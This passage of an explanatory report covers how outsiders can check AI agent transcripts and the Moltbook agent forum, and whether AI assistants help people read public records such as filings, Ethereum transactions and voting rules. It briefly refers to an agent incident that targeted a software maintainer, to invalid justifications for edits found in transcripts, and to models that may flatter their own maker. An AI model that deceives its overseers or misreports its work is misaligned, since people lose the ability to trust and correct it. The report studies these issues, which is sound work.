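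Outsiders could check some of AISI's work. Järviniemi and colleagues published the full edited summary and their list of 15 kinds of invalid justification, so a programmer can judge whether the edits were clear and the justifications invalid. It is much harder to tell whether the quoted excerpts are typical, and the researchers say they picked some for clarity. Only a few staff at AISI and Anthropic could analyse the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted versions. Few outsiders could repeat the experiment, because Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation.

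The two accounts are also not fully independent, because the organisations shared and discussed their findings throughout. METR is due to receive the transcripts for its own review. Anthropic has published the transcript of the worst incident found in July, so anyone with the skill and patience can check the company's analysis against it.

### Moltbook, a forum that anyone could watch

Few members of the public have read any of these transcripts. Many more looked at Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum where AI agents posted and humans watched. It opened on 28 January 2026 and had over 150,000 registered agents within three days. By 31 January they were posting nearly 43,000 times a day. Screenshots showed agents discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and declaring humanity obsolete.

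Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity", meaning the point at which AI supposedly outruns human control. News outlets around the world treated the posts as signs of emerging machine intelligence, and a cryptocurrency associated with the idea rose 1,800 percent. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, describes this reaction and argues that people were behind most of what caused it. Nobody seems to have surveyed visitors to find out what they typically believed, but the most widely repeated conclusion went well beyond the evidence.

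Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have. Journalists found a flaw that let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from AI, found that several of the most popular screenshots traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site. Readers could in principle have discovered that those posts did not exist, since the forum was open to everyone.

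Li tried to measure human involvement from the timing of posts. The software behind most agents woke them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, whereas a person could prompt an agent at any moment. Li's measure is the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has a coefficient of variation of about 0.18. One with gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours has the same average gap but a coefficient of about 1.44. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

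Li classified 15.3 percent of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts as autonomous, 54.8 percent as human-influenced and the rest as unclear. Li also found that none of six viral themes, including consciousness and the new religion, first appeared in a post by a clearly autonomous agent.

Timing is an indirect measure, though. An agent might post irregularly because of an unreliable internet connection. An owner who prompts an agent at midnight might dictate every word or just tell it to write something interesting. The classification also was not significantly related to promotional language in the posts or to the characteristics of the owners' Twitter accounts. For two of the six themes, Li could not classify the first author by timing.

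Li's main supporting evidence is a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent of authors had irregular timing, against 36.9 percent overall, which Li attributes to people returning first. But over the first few days, the share that looked autonomous rose to 47.9 percent, from 9.2 percent before the shutdown. Li says this is because automatic agents did not need reconnecting, which conflicts with the first explanation. The 54.8 percent is therefore best treated as a rough estimate of human involvement, not a count of posts that humans wrote.

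Other researchers reached a similar conclusion without relying on timing. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that owners' configuration files determined what agents believed, how they communicated and which topics they took up. *Form Without Function* (2026) finds that agents' instructions explained most of the site's dynamics and that agents rarely argued with each other. Moltbook also gave agents instructions, and Li found the phrase "my human" in them. Before the shutdown, 17.2 percent of posts used that phrase or similar language, which visitors could easily have mistaken for affection or resentment.

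Moltbook easily passed the first two of the four steps to public understanding, since people knew about it and could open it. Many still drew the wrong conclusion, partly because the public record lacked the information they needed. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reproduces a post that tells other agents, "You're not exercising agency. You're filling the gap." Visitors couldn't tell from the post whether the model had produced the idea on its own or its owner had asked for it.

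### Why most transcripts stay private

Publishing the owners' instructions would have answered many of the questions about Moltbook, but it would also have exposed whatever else the owners had told their agents. Even the short flight transcript shows where an employee will be on 12 May. When an agent handles email, its logs include messages from people who never chose to use it.

People can sometimes be identified from published records even after their names are removed. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, replacing their names with numbers. Reporters at the *New York Times* soon identified one of them, a 62-year-old woman in Georgia, from her searches. An agent's transcript can be more revealing than a list of searches because it may include whole documents.

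A company's transcripts may contain secrets it wants to protect, such as its software, prices and customer lists, as well as confidential instructions from the agent's developer. Developers often show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, partly to stop rivals from training on the full text. Järviniemi and colleagues had access to the complete reasoning of every model they analysed, which most customers would not get.

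Redaction protects people but can remove evidence that readers need. AISI's published excerpts replace the names of the maintainer and the projects with placeholders. Withholding the name of someone who was the target of an attack is clearly right, but it stops readers from looking up the maintainer and judging how obvious it was that this was a real person. Anthropic did not name the organisations in its 9 October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so it gave less detail about each case.

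Kapoor and colleagues could publish all their logs because the tasks came from benchmarks rather than customers. Open transcripts therefore mostly show how agents behave in tests. Anthropic has given METR access to more sensitive records under an initial eight-week contract. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who are allowed to share confidential information.

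## AI assistants as readers of public records

Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts because AI did most of the reading. Anyone can now use a similar assistant at little or no cost. Most studies of spending files, payments to doctors and company accounts date from a time when reading a large record required a paid expert or a lot of spare time. If an assistant can do that work, those studies may underestimate what ordinary people can learn.

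Investors are the best-studied group of users, and their forecasts can be scored against what later happened.

### Investors with and without training

Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023) had ChatGPT summarise companies' filings. The summaries were much shorter than the originals and explained the market's reaction better. The model could evidently pick out what mattered to investors, but the result doesn't show that any investor understood more.

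In *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information*, Blankespoor, Croom and Grant (2024) surveyed 2,175 people who invest their own money. They found that 47 percent had used generative AI for investing, and 15 percent did so at least weekly. Investors with more financial education used it for harder tasks, such as comparing companies, and with more kinds of documents. Blankespoor and her co-authors warn that the gap between skilled and unskilled investors may widen. They recruited respondents online and through a trading app with its own chatbot, so their figures probably overstate use among investors in general.

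An experiment by Alex Kim and four colleagues tested that warning. LeCompte, in *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors*, describes how it worked:

1. The researchers sorted participants into sophisticated and unsophisticated investors with some opening questions.
2. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote two summaries of each earnings call, in which managers discuss their company's results. One summary was for people with little financial knowledge and the other for experienced investors.
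3. Each participant received, at random, the raw transcripts or one of the two kinds of summary, for two similar companies whose names the researchers had removed.
4. Participants predicted whether each company's earnings would rise or fall the next year, and divided an imaginary $1,000 between the two shares and cash.

Sophisticated investors' forecasts were 18 percent more accurate with summaries that matched their level than with raw transcripts, and unsophisticated investors' forecasts were 7 percent more accurate. If the two groups had accuracy scores of 60 and 50 with transcripts (invented figures), they would score about 71 and 54 with summaries, and the gap between them would grow from 10 points to 17.

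This is good evidence that AI can help people with little training draw better conclusions from a real disclosure. But the researchers chose the document and supplied a summary at the right level, so participants didn't have to find the record or decide what to ask about it.

### When ChatGPT stopped working

ChatGPT's outages allow a different test, because they interrupt everyone's access at times that have little to do with the stock market. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, studied eight major outages between February and August 2023. According to SMU, the Singapore university where Cheng and Lin teach, trading on the New York Stock Exchange fell by roughly 6 percent during the outages. The drop was larger for companies with fresh news and for those with more of their shares held by institutions that trade often. Prices also moved less in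 ways that suggest well-informed investors were trading less.

*GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) compared five-minute intervals inside and outside outages and found that individual investors also traded less during outages, with volume down 5.6 percent. *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025) describes research by Xiumin Martin and co-authors in which individuals' trading around earnings calls came to resemble that of institutions after ChatGPT's release. The resemblance nearly disappeared during outages, so ChatGPT is a likely cause.

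Outages are strong evidence that people use ChatGPT to trade, but weak evidence that it helps them understand companies, because a person who buys whatever the chatbot seems to favour would also stop trading when it went down. The title of He's paper refers to herding, in which investors all trade the same way. This could happen if many people asked one chatbot the same question.

The benefit to professionals is clearer. *Generative AI and Asset Management* finds that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 2 to 4 percent more a year, adjusted for risk, than those that didn't, while other kinds of fund did not benefit. The paper attributes the extra returns partly to the hedge funds' staff with AI skills. It also finds that their use of AI increased information asymmetry at first. A similar increase occurred when companies began filing machine-readable accounts.

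### Explaining a transaction before someone approves it

Blockchain users face a more immediate problem, because their wallet software asks them to approve transactions that many can't interpret. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *TxSum*, interviewed 16 users and found that even experienced ones often approved transactions blindly. They then built a system of four AI agents to explain Ethereum transactions:

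- The first agent scans each transfer and scores how uncertain it is about the meaning.
- If the score is high, the second looks up the contract's documentation.
- The third writes a plain-English explanation.
- The fourth checks the draft against the raw record, and removes unsupported claims before the next draft.

Twenty people each looked at nine transactions, some with only a standard display of the record and others with added explanations. The table gives the share of comprehension questions they answered correctly.

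| Transactions | Record only | With a single AI agent | With the four-agent system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 88.2% | 94.1% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 64.7% | 76.5% | 88.2% |
| Complex | 35.3% | 52.9% | 76.5% |

In a second test, ten participants saw only the record, and ten others also saw the four-agent system's explanations. The group with explanations refused 88 percent of malicious transactions, compared with 36 percent for the other group, and refused slightly fewer harmless ones. They correctly named the threat in only 72 percent of cases, so they refused some malicious transactions without understanding why they were malicious.

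These are large improvements, and the explanation arrives just as the user has to decide, in keeping with targeted transparency. But none of the participants was a novice. All had made at least three transactions of this kind in the previous six months, and nine were practitioners, researchers or developers. The sample was also small, and some answers may be missing, because the percentages in the table fit 17 people answering three questions each better than they fit 20. Three specialists checked the system's explanations and found that 24 percent of them got the transaction's outcome wrong. Participants nonetheless rated the explanations as much more trustworthy and clear than the record alone.

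The system could explain these transactions because Ethereum's ledger records every step. An assistant could use a council's spending file to total the payments to a care company within seconds, but it could not tell what the money had bought, and a plausible guess would be worse than no answer.

### Errors on questions with public answers

Voting rules are a fair test of assistants because the correct answers are on official websites. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) describes a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools before the American midterm elections. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In October, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote contained wrong or outdated information, and 5.9 percent could have caused a voter to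 miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

Accuracy varied more by chatbot than by question. Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. When the researchers asked in Spanish, 32 percent of attempts produced no usable answer, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit says it got similar results on the ordinary website.

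In a harder test for the Washington Post, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots list the races and candidates for addresses in every American county. Among more than 3,000 guides, they found a Missouri Senate race that did not exist and Wyoming politicians listed for the wrong office. Many errors came from websites that seemed to be partly AI-generated. Publishing a record is less useful if an assistant finds an inaccurate copy of it first.

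The tests did not compare chatbots with what the same people would have found by themselves, so they don't show that voters would do better without AI. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that, on false stories spread by foreign states, chatbots did better than ordinary search results and the AI summaries above search results did worse. But spotting a well-known falsehood is probably easier than finding one county's current registration deadline.

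Consistency is a separate problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four similar questions. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but the average fell to 85.8 percent when a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the similar questions in a group. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already failed, so everyday error rates may well be lower. Most of the mistakes involved images, so models may be more reliable on text logs than on scanned invoices.

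Small error rates add up when a user asks many questions about a long document. If an assistant is right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will answer 20 questions without a mistake only 54 percent of the time (0.97²⁰). A user who doesn't know the subject will struggle to tell which answers are wrong.

### Looking for 100 problems in a million entries

Searching a log for misconduct is harder than answering questions about it, because most entries are innocent. Suppose a log has a million entries, of which 100 record a real problem. An AI reader catches 95 percent of the problems and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else:

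- real problems flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- innocent entries flagged: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- share of flags that are real: 95 ÷ 10,094 = 0.94%

The AI assistant classifies 99 percent of all entries correctly, but more than 99 of every 100 flags it raises are false. Catching every problem would raise the share of correct flags only to 0.99 percent. Reducing false flags would raise it much more.

| Innocent entries wrongly flagged | Total flags | Share that are real |
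|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,094 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,095 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 195 | 49% |

A company or regulator could still use the longest of these lists. At five minutes per flag, one person could check all 10,094 in about 21 working weeks, far less time than it would take to read a million entries. A volunteer is unlikely to do that, and one who posted the unchecked list online would be making thousands of false accusations. A second AI reader could cut the list to about 190 flags, nearly half of them real, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to the first reader's, which is unlikely if both are copies of the same model.

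The arithmetic is much kinder to someone who already has a reason for suspicion. Suppose people who ask an assistant about their own benefit refusal turn out to have a real problem one time in five. With the same error rates, 96 percent of the flags they get would be real:

(0.2 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.96

Assistants may therefore be more useful to people who have a question about one record, and can get that record, than to armchair auditors searching a whole database.

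### Who asks, and whose assistant answers

Many people don't use assistants to read disclosures. The Chinese University of Hong Kong's business school describes research in which individual investors rarely asked AI to summarise company filings, while financially knowledgeable users went on to deeper analysis. In Blankespoor's survey, too, market data and news articles were the most common material. An assistant makes a record easier to read, but users still have to know that the record exists and might answer their question.

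Giving people a summary they didn't ask for can help. *Enhancing Investor Engagement with AI-Summarized Disclosures* (2025) reports a field experiment in which investors received AI summaries of annual reports during conference calls. Companies with summaries received 46 percent more questions than those without, and more of those questions came from less experienced investors. The questions also followed the summaries' topics more closely. Whoever controls the summary can therefore influence what people ask about, even if everything in it is true.

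This matters most when the assistant comes from the company under examination. Someone who asks ChatGPT to explain OpenAI's safety framework relies on OpenAI for both the document and the explanation. A company's model may describe its documents favorably even if the company intends no bias, and omissions are hard to notice, as the stock answers from DeepSeek's R1 on Chinese politics showed. Asking a rival's model the same question is an easy check, though rival models may share blind spots. For sensitive records, a user with the technical skill could run an open-weight model on their own computer.

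An assistant can also make people more confident without making them better informed. *The Double-Edged Mind* reports a 374-person experiment in which access to a chatbot made participants more likely to enter the stock market and stay in it. According to the paper's title, such tools also strengthen "confirmation-seeking", the habit of looking for support for existing beliefs.

### An experiment on lay understanding

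The experiment with summaries of earnings calls is a good model for a direct test, because it assigned the AI's help at random and compared people with different levels of skill. Muhn (2025), in *AI, Investor Expertise, and Investment Decisions*, registered a study of the same question. A version for public records might go like this:

1. Researchers choose council accounts, register entries and agent transcripts whose contents they have checked thoroughly. They plant known problems in half and leave the other half clean.
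2. They recruit members of the public and specialists, and give each person, at random, the record alone, the record with an independent assistant, the record with an assistant from the organisation that produced it, or a journalist's short article about it.
3. Participants write their own questions to the assistant.
4. Everyone answers a test with a known answer key and says how sure they are of each answer.

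Lay understanding would have improved if members of the public with an assistant found more of the planted problems without raising more false alarms about the clean records. Confidence that rose faster than accuracy would be a warning sign. Researchers would need about 385 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 50 to 60 percent on a single question. Detecting a 10-point difference between specialists' gains and the public's would take about twice as many people per group.

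Participants in a laboratory test would all be given the record, so the test couldn't show whether people would get to it in real life. To find out, a city could include links to the relevant log and an AI assistant in a random half of its letters refusing benefits. Researchers could then survey everyone who received a letter, including those who never clicked, and compare how many people in each group could correctly explain the decision and how many appealed successfully.
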